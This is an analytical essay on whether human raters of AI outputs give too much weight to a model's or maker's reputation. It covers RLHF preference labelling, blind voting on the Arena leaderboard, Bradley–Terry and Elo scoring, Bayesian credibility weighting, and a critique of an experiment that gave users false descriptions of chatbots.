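# Reputation anchoring in human raters who judge AI model outputs

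## How people rate AI outputs and where reputation can enter

Reputation anchoring means giving a model's prior reputation more weight in a rating than the evidence warrants. A model's reputation is whatever a rater believes about it or its maker before seeing the output, such as that it writes well or invents references. When raters anchor on reputation, their ratings lag behind changes in quality, so they keep scoring an improved model like its weaker predecessor and, for a while, overrate a model that has got worse.

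Developers train models on human ratings, and some of the best-known public leaderboards use them too. If raters consistently favour familiar names, that bias could affect both the models and their rankings. How much it can affect ratings depends on how people rate outputs and what they can see when they do.

### Scores and comparisons

In a scale rating, a person rates one output with one to five stars, a point on a continuous line, or a label of good or bad. In a pairwise comparison, the person sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one.

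*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of how researchers use human feedback to improve text generation, identifies two weaknesses of single scores. Reducing a complex answer to one number is hard and badly defined, so scores vary a lot, and they may fail to separate outputs of similar quality. Rankings tend to be easier to collect, which is possibly why developers favour them for training, where they need a lot of data. However, a vote for A over B doesn't show whether both answers were excellent or both were poor. Some interfaces collect some of this missing information. NVIDIA, for instance, has annotators compare two models' answers to a question about a driving clip by choosing from five options, from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", with a further button for marking both as bad.

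Reputation probably affects the two formats to different degrees. A rater deciding whether a single answer deserves three stars or four needs a standard, and can easily use their expectations of the company that made the model. In a comparison, the rater can judge each answer against the other, but this reduces the influence of reputation only if the rater doesn't know which company's model wrote which answer.

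### From a vote to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. In one of the survey's examples, the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. One answer starts with people going to the moon, and the other with the moon being a satellite. A paid rater, usually called a labeller, prefers the first, and this vote goes into a large file of similar votes. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these votes. Given a prompt and an answer, it outputs a number, which is higher for answers that labellers would probably choose. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high numbers. The labeller's vote therefore has a small influence on the language model's answers, even to prompts that no labeller saw.

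Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described a well-known version of this procedure in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). Their labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking gives a comparison for every pair of answers, from six comparisons for four answers to thirty-six for nine.

All of this assumes that the vote records a preference about the answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it doesn't always. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people often respond without holding a real opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever cues are available. In their tests on two sets of human feedback data, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They grant that when one answer is clearly better, the vote is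 likely to reflect a stable preference. A company's name is a cue that could decide a close call, but it would presumably matter much less when one answer is plainly wrong.

If a labeller votes for an answer partly because of the company's name, the reward model normally can't learn to prefer that company directly, because it gets only the text. It could instead learn to prefer whatever the company's answers tend to have in common, such as their tone or layout. The bias would then remain, but it would be hard to recognise as an effect of reputation.

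### From a vote to a ranking

A model arena is a public site where users vote between the outputs of two models, and the votes produce a ranking. The most prominent one began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. Any follow-up prompts before the vote go to the same two models. The site reveals both names only after the vote, and then draws a new pair.

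That order is a form of blinding, which means hiding an output's source from the rater until the rating is recorded. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are revealed don't affect the ranking.

A newly released model joins the table once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Companies can also enter unreleased models under a code name and see the results privately. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) object that a company can test many variants this way, publish the best score and drop the rest. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before one release. This practice can skew the ranking even when votes are blind, and the effect doesn't depend on what voters believe about Meta.

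The simplest way to turn votes into a ranking would be to count how often each model wins. As Singh and colleagues explain, this ignores the strength of the opponents: a middling model that mostly met weak ones would look very good. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, a formula that turns many pairwise votes into one strength score per model. If θA and θB are the strengths of models A and B, the chance that A wins a vote against B is

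P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θA − θB)))

The predicted vote share depends only on the difference between the two strengths. Suppose A has strength 1.0 and B has 0.6. The difference is 0.4, exp(−0.4) is about 0.67, and 1/(1 + 0.67) is about 0.60, so A should win roughly 60 votes in 100. In practice, the operators start from the votes and look for the strengths that make those votes most likely.

Reputation could produce the same result as a real difference in quality. If A and B are equally good, but voters see the names and lean towards A by 0.4 on this scale, A again wins about 60 votes in 100, and the fit again puts A ahead by 0.4. Someone who has only the vote counts cannot tell whether A is better or just better liked. Reward models in RLHF usually use the same formula, with the reward for each answer in place of the strength of each model, so they have the same problem.

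An analyst who knows which votes a bias may affect can correct for it by adding a term inside the exponent and estimating its size from the data. Arena had begun turning a tenth of its direct chats, in which the user picks a model by name, into battles between two randomly drawn models. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it started counting the votes from those battles and found two biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier turns of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias but didn't explain the second. Brand loyalty would produce it, but so would a preference for answers that continue in the style of the conversation.

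### What the rater knows

Arena's battles and NVIDIA's comparisons hide the models' names from raters. RLHF labelling mostly does too, partly because the competing answers usually come from the model in training and closely related models, so a company name would hardly distinguish them. Labellers may still know which company is paying for the work. That knowledge applies equally to every answer, so it could raise or lower scores on a scale but should have little effect on a choice between two answers.

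In other settings, raters can see the name of the product or model they are judging. This is true of people who click a thumbs-up inside a chat product, fill in a satisfaction survey, or test an assistant at work for their employer. Arena also has a mode like this, called Side by Side, where the user picks two models by name and compares them. Arena collects these votes for research but leaves them out of its rankings because the models are not anonymous. Ratings like these also have a selection problem, which is easy to mistake for an effect of the name. People mostly use products they already like, so a satisfaction score may be high because of who answers the survey, even if the name has no effect on their ratings.

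In some ratings, the model's name is hidden but the rater can guess it anyway. An identity leak is any feature of a blinded output, such as its style or a self-description, that reveals the source. Arena's converted chats are a mixed case, because the user chooses a model by name and moments later has to judge two answers without names.

The rater can also be an LLM judge, a language model that scores or ranks the outputs of other models. Developers can give it the name of the source or withhold it, as they can with human raters.

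### Reputation anchoring and the things it resembles

The most direct way to test whether names influence ratings is to show people the same output under different names. The resulting change in rating is the label effect. A label effect doesn't by itself show that the rater made a mistake.

A model's reputation is usually evidence about its outputs. If a rater cannot check a legal citation and knows that a model has a record of inventing citations, it is sensible to mark the model's answer down a little. Reputation anchoring begins when the penalty is larger than the record justifies, or when it stays the same after the record has improved. Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for how far evidence should shift a belief, determines how large a penalty is justified. Revising a belief by less than the rule prescribes is underreaction, and revising it by more is overreaction. A rater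 who anchors on a reputation underreacts to the output on the screen and, over time, to the model's recent outputs as a whole.

This distinguishes reputation anchoring from the classic anchoring effect in psychology. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune, asked subjects whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10, and 45 in the group that got a 65. The number on the wheel carries no information about the United Nations, so any influence it has is an error. Some influence from a reputation is justified, though how much is disputed. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the classic result applies to model ratings, or that every label effect is another instance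 of it.

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears on the screen, such as the preference for the left-hand answer in Arena's converted chats. Randomly swapping the sides cancels it out on average, but doesn't cancel out the effect of reputation, which is tied to the model's name. Ratings can also show order effects, in which the previous item influences the rating of the current one. Assimilation moves the rating towards that of the previous item, and a contrast effect moves it away. Either can occur even if the rater has never heard of any of the models.

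Voters can reward long answers without knowing who wrote them, so hiding model names doesn't remove this preference. When Arena adjusted its ranking in August 2024 for answer length and markdown (headings, lists and bold type), the order of the models changed. The effects of length and reputation could still be hard to separate if people come to know a company by its long, heavily formatted answers.

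Some people also give lower ratings to anything labeled as AI output. This label effect changes how AI output is rated relative to human work. A rater who dislikes all AI writing equally will score every model lower but still rank the models in the right order. Reputation anchoring, by contrast, changes how models are rated relative to one another, or how one model is rated relative to its own past.

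### How quickly a reputation can go out of date

A lag in ratings matters when models change quickly, as they did in autumn 2026. On 9 September, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at the top of its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmark tests into one score. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Google's newest model led the index. By 18 November, Carbon had fallen behind three newer models. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placed Google's own Neon third, one point above Carbon and behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. A rater whose opinions lagged by two months would still have been judging by September's order.

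A rater who is slow to learn which model now ranks first may not misjudge its outputs by much. The gaps at the top are often a point or two, which an ordinary user might never notice, and a benchmark index does not measure exactly what people value in a chat. Larger jumps are a better reason to worry about outdated reputations. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put that model at 53 on 30 September. Google's previous model above its lighter Flash class, by then more than seven months old, was at 30. A rater who had decided in the spring that Google's models were weak, and who scored Argon on that basis, would have been badly wrong.

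New models also appear so often that few people can form a separate opinion of each, so they are likely to rely on the maker's name instead. Arena's changelog lists thirteen additions to the text ranking in September 2026 alone. Many people had little besides the name to judge Google's new models by, because both Argon and Carbon went first to selected users. Everyone else had to judge the company by its older models or by what they read.

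## Four views of reputation in ratings

People who judge a new model by its maker's name may be making a mistake, or they may be making sensible use of the little they know. Which of these is true may not matter if they never see the name. Some of the four main views on this are compatible, since a person can believe both that reputation affects ratings and that it should. The direct conflict is over whether hiding the names solves the problem.

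### Raters judge a model against what they expected

Most people hear about a model before they use it, from a launch post, a leaderboard or a colleague. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) argue that what people hear first still shapes their ratings after they have used the model. They gave people accurate, flattering or modest descriptions of a model, and found that using it for three tasks narrowed the gap in impressions but did not close it.

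Morabito and colleagues start from an old idea in consumer research, that satisfaction depends on how a product compares with what the buyer expected. In the usual, optimistic version, the effect of advertising wears off as people gain experience and adjust their expectations. Morabito and colleagues think it wears off only partly, so they would read user ratings as "experience relative to expectation, not capability in isolation". They trust the work people produce with a model more than people's opinions of the model.

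A good reputation could raise or lower a rating. A flattering description might make a mediocre answer look clever, but it might also leave the user disappointed. Morabito and colleagues warn employers that overselling a tool to get staff to adopt it may leave the staff less satisfied. So this view implies that ratings partly reflect something other than the model, but not that the most admired company always gets the best ratings.

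They propose either hiding the model's identity from raters or asking raters beforehand what they expect and adjusting the ratings for their answers. They want one of these done for satisfaction surveys, ratings inside products and preference data.

They also extend the argument to the votes behind public leaderboards, where it is weaker. Each of their participants used one model under one name and rated it on scales, whereas a voter in an arena compares two answers without seeing the models' names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) gives a simple model of a vote that helps show why this difference matters. The voter sees two answers, with apparent quality qA and qB, and has a threshold r for an acceptable answer. If both fall below r, the voter clicks "both are bad". Otherwise the voter picks the one that seems better.

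The threshold doesn't affect the choice between A and B. A voter who expects a lot from AI in general will reject more pairs, but won't favour either model as a result. Expecting a lot from one particular company can raise qA without changing qB, but only if the voter knows or suspects which answer came from that company.

### A track record is evidence

An insurer still expects some risk of a crash from a driver who has gone one year without a claim, because it combines the driver's own record with the average for similar drivers. It gives the driver's record more weight as the years add up. Actuaries call this credibility theory. The formula in OpenActTexts' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an online actuarial textbook, is a weighted average of the two.

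Judging a new model from a known company is much like judging a new driver from a known group. One good answer may be luck, and the quality of the company's earlier models helps a rater estimate how likely that is. A rater who ignored this information would, on average, be less accurate than one who gave it the right weight. On this view, a competent rater will show a label effect, and only its size is open to dispute.

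The same reasoning gives a standard for the size. Call the rater's estimate of the model's quality before seeing any outputs the prior. Its uncertainty, τ², is the average squared distance between such a prior and the true quality. The rater then sees n outputs. Each gives a noisy reading of the model's quality, with variance σ², and the average of these readings is the evidence. The new estimate is

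estimate = prior + k(evidence − prior)

The number k is how far the rater should move from the rating the reputation suggests toward the rating the outputs support, as a fraction of the gap between them. At k = 0 the rater ignores the outputs, and at k = 1 the rater ignores the reputation.

The best k is the one that makes the expected squared error smallest. The error has two sources. The prior gets a weight of 1 − k, and its error has variance τ². The evidence gets a weight of k, and because it averages n readings, its error has variance σ²/n. If the two errors are unrelated, the expected squared error is

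(1 − k)²τ² + k²σ²/n

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives (1 − k)τ² = kσ²/n, and solving for k gives

k = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

If both errors follow a normal distribution, Bayes' rule gives this answer. If they don't, it is still the best weighted average. The rater should give more weight to the evidence when they have seen more outputs, when the outputs are less noisy, or when the reputation is less reliable.

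Suppose a model has a reputation of 60 out of 100, its outputs average 80, and σ² equals τ². After one output k is 1/2, so the correct estimate is 70. After four outputs k is 4/5, and the correct estimate is 76. A rater who treats the noise variance as three times its true size attributes too much of the gap between the outputs and the reputation to luck, and gives 65 after one output and 71.4 after four.

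| Outputs seen | Correct k | Correct estimate | k with noise tripled | Estimate with noise tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 70 | 0.25 | 65 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 76 | 0.57 | 71.4 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 79.0 | 0.87 | 77.4 |

The second rater is anchored and gives the reputation more weight than the formula allows. This is hard to detect from the ratings alone, because 65 and 70 both lie between the reputation and the evidence, and telling which is correct requires some idea of σ² and τ². The anchored rater's estimates also keep improving, and are within two points of the correct estimate after twenty outputs. Stone and Zafar (2010), in *Bayesian Social Learning, Conformity, and Stubbornness*, used a similar Bayesian benchmark to check whether sports journalists revise their football rankings enough.

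For a company's name, τ² depends on how much the company's models differ in quality. If they are all about equally good, the name is a reliable guide to the next one. Google's recent models were uneven, since Gemini 4 Argon was far ahead of its predecessor. Anyone who knew that should have given the name little weight.

A new release should also make a rater less sure of the old reputation. The textbook formula assumes that a policyholder's risk stays the same from year to year, but an AI company can replace its model overnight. If a release quadruples τ² in the example, k for a single output rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the correct estimate rises from 70 to 76. A rater who doesn't know about the release and still answers 70 is now anchored, even though that answer was right the week before. Ratings may often lag because raters read the outputs well but don't realise that the old reputation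 has become a much less reliable guide.

The right value of σ² depends on what the rater is judging. If it is this particular answer, the only noise comes from the rater misreading it. Anyone can check a short sum in seconds, so k should be close to 1 and the company's name should hardly matter. For a legal citation that the rater can't check, k should be much lower. If the rater is judging the model, σ² also has to include the variation between the model's answers, because one answer is only one sample. A rater who isn't sure whether the stars are for the answer or the model could reasonably use either value.

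The weakest assumption here is that reputations are right on average. A reputation that owes a lot to marketing may be too high, and some of that excess stays in the rating even when the rater gives the reputation the mathematically correct weight. Defenders of track records can reply that a rater with no reason to distrust the reputation has reasoned well from bad information. By that standard, the people who believed a false description in the experiment by Morabito and colleagues weren't necessarily irrational. They might still have given the description too much weight after three tasks, but showing that would require estimates of σ² and τ², which the experiment wasn't designed to measure.

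### Why a hundred good judges can share one error

Correct individual judgments can still produce a bad measurement when averaged. Suppose 100 raters each see one output of the model from the example, and each correctly reports 70. (In practice the outputs would vary, and the reports would scatter around 70.) Adding another 900 raters would leave the average at 70, because extra raters average out the noise in the outputs but don't remove the effect of the prior of 60 that they all share.

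The raters have seen 100 outputs between them, and a single person who had seen all 100 would use k = 100/101 and arrive at 79.8. Averaging the raters' separate reports is a mistake because it counts the same reputation 100 times, as if each rater had discovered it independently.

Whether this matters depends on how the rating is used. Someone choosing a tool after seeing one output wants the 70, because it is the best available guess about how the tool will perform, while someone measuring models wants the 80. Leaderboard readers who trust a company's track record can adjust the score for it themselves, but they can't easily remove its effect once raters have included it. The organisers of the Associated Press college football poll also seem to want a measurement. Stone and Zafar quote their instruction to voters: "Base your vote on performance, not reputation or preseason speculation."

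An analyst who knew the prior and the weight could calculate the evidence from the rating. If 60 + 0.5 × (evidence − 60) equals 70, the evidence was 80. Asking raters what they expect before they start, as proposed, would supply the prior. The weight is harder to get, and a wrong value causes a large error. An analyst who assumed k = 0.25 instead of 0.5 would conclude that the outputs averaged 100 instead of 80.

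Published ratings also affect reputations. Suppose the 70 appears on a leaderboard and the next group of raters uses it as their prior, with the same uncertainty as before. They report 75, and the group after them reports 77.5, with each group closing half of the remaining gap. Raters who triple the noise would go from 65 to 68.8 and then to 71.6. In both cases, the error shrinks over time if the model stays the same. But companies now replace their models so often that a model may be gone before its rating becomes accurate.

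### Anonymous voting has already removed the problem

Arena's operators try to prevent reputation anchoring by hiding the models' names. Raters who don't know which model wrote an output can't give too much weight to its reputation, and their shared prior is the same for every model. Arena tells its users that models stay anonymous during voting "to ensure fairness and eliminate potential bias". Its founders have followed this rule since their first ranking, which they published a week after opening the site and based only on votes cast while the names were hidden.

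Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe several further safeguards in *Chatbot Arena*. The site picks the two models, so fans of a company can't seek out its model and vote for it. The operators drop conversations that contain the names of models or companies, such as Claude or OpenAI, which removes most cases where a model identifies itself. They ask for comparisons because it is hard to get a large crowd to apply one grading standard. The crowd's votes also agreed well with those of expert raters, which would be surprising if the crowd were voting for brands, though experts can have favourite brands too.

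Blind votes can also reveal differences between versions of a product that share a name. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December ranking update from LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, reported separate scores for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The March version had 1,201 points and the June version 1,152, which means the March version should win about 57 of every 100 votes between them. LMSYS was surprised and suggested that the crowd might have changed, since people had judged the two versions in different months. It put the March version back on the site, where that version still did well in its first 1,000 new votes.

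Until then, LMSYS had pooled the votes for both versions under the name GPT-4. Pooling votes this way can make a ranking lag even if every voter judges the new version perfectly. The Bradley–Terry model treats a model's strength as fixed, so old votes count as much as new ones. If a company changes its model without changing the name, the old votes hold the score near its old level. Arena's earlier Elo system, borrowed from chess, gave recent votes more weight but produced less stable scores. LMSYS switched to Bradley–Terry and gave each dated version its own entry. Separate entries solve the problem as long as companies announce their changes.

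The largest study on this side of the argument, by Chen and colleagues, used 1.26 million votes that Arena collected between May 2023 and August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. In their model of a vote, r rose as people got used to better AI, while the choice between A and B stayed the same. A ranking based on comparisons can therefore stay the same even when people's expectations of AI change a lot.

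Their study is less helpful on reputation itself. They write, "Verdicts are blind, so a person cannot judge a model by its reputation," but they treat this as a feature of the site rather than testing it. If people who recognised a well-known model's style had steadily given it a few extra votes, its share of the wins would also have been flat.

### People can recognise an answer without its name

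The case against relying on blind votes is that raters may still work out which model wrote an answer, so its reputation can still influence them. Morabito and colleagues recommend blinding on the condition that raters can't do this. A model's answers tend to have recognizable wording, length and layout. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that software using simple features of the text can identify a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy.

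People can also learn to recognize these habits. Someone who uses one assistant every day knows how it tends to open an answer and when it uses bulleted lists. Arena reveals the models' names after each vote, so a regular voter sees two labelled examples of house style each time. After a few hundred votes, some voters have probably learned to recognize some of these styles.

A rater's hunch that an answer sounds like a respected model could settle a close call. Wrong guesses matter less than right ones because they give the benefit of the reputation to some other model. These errors would mostly cancel out over many votes if raters guessed at random, but well-regarded companies gain a little if raters guess slightly better than chance.

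Defenders of anonymous voting can fairly say that this is only a series of possibilities. Classifiers are trained to tell models apart, but most visitors to an arena want help with a question and may never wonder which model is answering. Much of what would look like brand loyalty also has an innocent explanation. A voter who always picks the warm, chatty answer may simply like that tone, and the ranking should reflect that preference.

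### How small a bias would be enough

If a few voters recognise models and favour the ones they admire, the effect on each vote might be tiny. The Bradley–Terry formula shows how such an effect would change the results. Suppose two models are equally good, but the better reputation of one adds 0.2 to its log-odds of winning, which is the logarithm of its wins divided by its losses. Since exp(0.2) is about 1.22, that model gets about 1.22 votes for each vote its rival gets. This is 55% of the total, or eleven wins in twenty votes instead of ten.

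To see what this does to a leaderboard, it has to go onto the leaderboard's scale. At its launch, Arena adopted the Elo scale, on which the chance that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((RB − RA)/400))

where RA and RB are the two ratings. The formula is the same as Bradley–Terry apart from the units. As Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* explains, one multiplies the Bradley–Terry strength by 400/ln 10, which is about 173.7. An advantage of 0.2 therefore comes to about 35 Elo points.

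That is a lot at the top of the table, where scores are close. In the text ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, 34 points separated Gemini 4 Carbon in first place (1,527) from Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 in fifteenth (1,493). Second place was 7 points behind first, a gap at which the leader should win about 51 votes in 100.

The figure of 0.2 does not come from these votes, which were blind, and the true effect may be zero. But an effect much smaller than 0.2 could still matter. Suppose a quarter of the votes come from people who recognise a model and lean towards it by 0.2, and the rest are unaffected. The model would then win about 51.2% of its votes against equally good rivals, which is worth roughly 9 points, still more than the gap between first and second place.

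Collecting more votes doesn't remove the bias, just as recruiting more raters didn't in the earlier example. The margin of error on a 55% share is about plus or minus three percentage points with 1,000 votes and about 0.3 with 100,000, so the operators become more certain of a number that is still five points too high. Chen and colleagues also point to recent work in which removing a handful of votes changed which model ranked first, so the top position can be fragile even without bias.

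### Where the views part

Whether a name alone moves ratings is the easiest of the disputed points to test, because researchers can measure the label effect directly. Finding an effect would settle less than one might hope, since Morabito and colleagues already think names move ratings, people who defend track records think they should, and Arena's operators hide names to prevent the effect. A clear finding of no effect would be more surprising, since it would make most of the argument unnecessary.

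The first two camps disagree about whether raters correct too slowly. A rating that stays close to an old reputation is not enough to show that they do, as the worked example shows. One also needs to know how noisy the evidence was and how reliable the reputation had been, and studies of AI ratings rarely measure either. Raters may also correct too slowly in some settings and too fast in others, such as after a single spectacular failure.

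Arena's operators and their critics disagree about whether reputation influences raters who see no model names. A classifier's accuracy shows that the text contains enough information to identify a model, but it doesn't show that voters notice or care. Arena may already have useful data on this. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), when a company releases a model that it first tested there under a code name, the early score counts as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in. Arena should therefore have votes on some models from both before and after the public had heard of them. A jump in score between the two periods would suggest that reputation affects votes, although the voters and the competing models would also have changed.

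The last point is whether the effect is large enough to change a ranking or a trained model. Whether it changes a ranking depends on the gap between models, so 9 points can decide first place but make no difference to a model that trails by 200. The effect on training is harder to reason about. Arena shares some of its users' feedback with developers and has told users that their preferences have already changed how companies train their models. A bias too small to reorder a leaderboard could still shift a model towards the style of the favoured answers, because training repeatedly rewards whatever the votes slightly favoured.

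## Experiments that misdescribe the model to its users

Researchers can measure a label effect by lying to people about which model they are using, but few have tried this with chatbots. Morabito and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment of this kind. They conclude that user ratings measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself", a stronger claim than their published numbers support.

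### Six models under true and false names

Morabito and colleagues recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific, a site where people take part in paid studies. Each person used one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Each family had a top, a middle and a bottom model, based on public benchmark rankings at the time.

Before starting, participants saw a landing page that named and described a model. For a third of them, the description matched the model they were about to use. Another third, the oversold group, read about a stronger model from the same family, and the undersold group read about a weaker one. Each model appeared under every name in its family, giving eighteen combinations with nine people in each.

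Participants then worked with the model on three tasks. They tried to generate an image as close as possible to a target picture, wrote a message applying for a job selling office furniture, and made up funny phrases from sets of initials such as B L M P F. They had to spend at least five minutes on each task, and the best entry in each won $10.

Participants rated the model before and after the tasks, using two questionnaires. One covered how useful and easy to use the model was, on a scale from 1 to 5. The other covered how intelligent it seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7 between opposites such as "foolish" and "sensible". After each task, participants also recorded whether the model had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations.

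### The gap before use

| Description | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The oversold group initially rated the model's intelligence 0.67 points higher than the undersold group did, a gap of about two thirds of a standard deviation. If the description had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in a thousand experiments. The gap in usefulness ratings was 0.25 points, and a gap that large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred.

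Most of the gap in intelligence ratings came from the undersold group, who rated their model 0.54 points below the group with accurate descriptions. The oversold group rated theirs 0.13 points above it, a difference well within chance. A weak name might therefore lower a model's ratings more than a strong name raises them. But this is only a hint, because most of the gap in usefulness ratings came from the oversold group, and neither group's usefulness ratings differed significantly from those of the group with accurate descriptions.

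Morabito and colleagues write that participants filled in the first questionnaires and then viewed the landing page. If that were the real order, the description couldn't have caused the starting gap. They probably misreported the order, because the questions ask about "this chatbot" and chance would very rarely produce such a large gap. Confirmation would still be useful, since the whole experiment depends on the order.

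### Why changes in ratings can't show anchoring

After the three tasks, the undersold group had raised their ratings, the oversold group had lowered theirs, and the group with accurate descriptions had lowered theirs slightly. People changed their ratings more when the description was further from the truth, and this held after adjusting for which model they had actually used.

Morabito and colleagues write that the groups' ratings nevertheless "remained differentiated across conditions", and they treat this as evidence that the description has a lasting effect. But the chart they cite shows how much each group's ratings changed. On its own, it doesn't show the final ratings, because groups can change by different amounts and still end up with the same ratings.

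The three invented outcomes below all start from the real intelligence ratings of 4.79 and 5.46.

| Invented outcome | Undersold group | Oversold group | Share of the starting gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap closes | 4.79 → 5.10 (+0.31) | 5.46 → 5.10 (−0.36) | None |
| Half the gap survives | 4.79 → 4.96 (+0.17) | 5.46 → 5.29 (−0.17) | About half |
| The gap reverses | 4.79 → 5.20 (+0.41) | 5.46 → 5.00 (−0.46) | Less than none |

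In every row the undersold group goes up and the oversold group goes down, just as in the experiment. Only the middle row would be evidence of anchoring. The changes are larger in the other two rows, where people have dropped the description completely or reacted against it. A strong relationship between misdescription and change is therefore evidence that people revised their opinions, but not that they revised them too little.

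The same point applies to the regression. Suppose that, among people who use the same real model, describing it as one tier higher raises the starting rating by s points and lowers the later change by c points. The description then raises the final rating by s − c. The regression shows that c is above zero, but the description has a lasting effect in its favour only if c is also smaller than s.

Morabito and colleagues don't report how much of the 0.67-point gap remained at the end, but readers can estimate it. The paper gives each group's average rating before use as a number and shows the average change only in a chart. Adding the changes read off the chart to the starting averages gives each group's approximate final rating, and so the remaining gap. Morabito and colleagues didn't test whether that gap was larger than chance would produce. Their significance tests cover the starting gap,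 the changes and the quality of the work.

### The groups used different models

Even a full table of after-use averages for the three groups would be hard to interpret, because the groups used different mixes of models. A top model can't be oversold by renaming it, since its family has no better model. Of the 54 people in the oversold group, 36 used a bottom model and 18 used a middle one. In the undersold group, 36 used a top model and 18 used a middle one.

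Suppose that after use, each step up in the description adds d points to a rating, and each step up in the real model adds m points. Compared with the undersold group, the oversold group's descriptions were on average 4/3 of a step higher and their real models 4/3 of a step lower. The gap between the groups is then

after-use gap = 4/3 × (d − m)

Before people use the real model, it can't influence their ratings, so the starting gap of 0.67 implies that d was about 0.5. Suppose that after the tasks d had fallen to 0.3 and m was 0.2. The gap between the groups would be 0.13, and it would look as if only a fifth of the description's effect had survived, when three fifths had. If d and m were equal, the gap would be zero and the description would seem to have no effect.

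The experiment does allow a much better comparison, between the 54 people who saw the name of a top model and the 54 who saw the name of a bottom one. In both groups, equal numbers had actually used each of the six models, so a difference between the groups' after-use ratings would come from the label rather than the models. Morabito and colleagues have the ratings for this comparison but don't report it.

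The mismatch in models between the groups also affects some of the findings about behaviour. On the phrase task, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, with less time between them, while undersold participants wrote longer messages and treated the model more like a collaborator. Morabito and colleagues attribute this to the description, but two thirds of the oversold group were using the weakest model in its family, and people who keep getting bad jokes may well ask again quickly, whatever they read beforehand. The undersold group were also the most likely to feel that the model had exceeded their expectations on this task, which could reflect their better models as well as their lower expectations.

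### Quality followed the real model

Morabito and colleagues also had GPT-5 score the finished work from 1 to 5 on several criteria. Using a model one step better raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations. Describing the model one step more favorably, from undersold to accurate or from accurate to oversold, raised it by 0.14, which was not statistically significant.

This is the evidence for the claim that quality depends on the model and not on what people hear about it. It supports the first half well. For the second half, the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.38 for the effect of the description. That range includes zero, but also an effect nearly as large as that of a better model. The experiment found no sign that a flattering description of a model changes what people produce with it, but it was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

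The real model made a clear difference to the phrases and the job messages, but no detectable difference to the images. This is awkward because the automated judge agreed with people most closely on the images.

To check the judge, three members of the research group marked 54 entries from each task without knowing which model or description was associated with each. The judge's scores correlated with the human marks at 0.30 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

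| Task | Between human raters | Between judge and human average | Did quality differ by real model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.39 | 0.58 | No clear difference |
| Job message | 0.28 | 0.17 | Yes |
| Funny phrases | 0.23 | 0.16 | Yes |

Morabito and colleagues point out that the human raters agreed with one another no better than this, at 0.30 on average, and that people differ about what is funny. That is a fair defence of the judge, but it doesn't make the scores a good measure of quality. The judge's scores rose with the real model, so it must have picked up something real in the messages and phrases, though it may have been something most people would not notice or value.

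### Whether better work led to better impressions

The low agreement matters most for the study's boldest claim, that people's impressions of a model have little to do with how well it performed. The correlation between a participant's quality score and the change in their rating was −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence, and neither was statistically significant.

A noisy measure of quality makes any real relationship look weaker. Part of the disagreement between the judge and the human raters comes from the humans, because an average of three people who often disagree is itself noisy. A standard correction for this raises the correlation from 0.30 to about 0.4, which is roughly how well the judge's scores would match the average of a very large panel. Now suppose that quality, as that panel would see it, has a true correlation of 0.3 with the change in people's impressions. Measured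 with the judge's scores, it would shrink to about 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. That is almost exactly the figure for intelligence, and with 162 people a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant. (Averaging over three tasks makes the scores somewhat more reliable, so the true shrinkage may be smaller.)

So a moderate link between performance and impressions could easily exist without showing up here. The judge was also less reliable for work done with GPT models, where its correlation with the human marks was 0.18, than for work done with Claude models, where it was 0.48.

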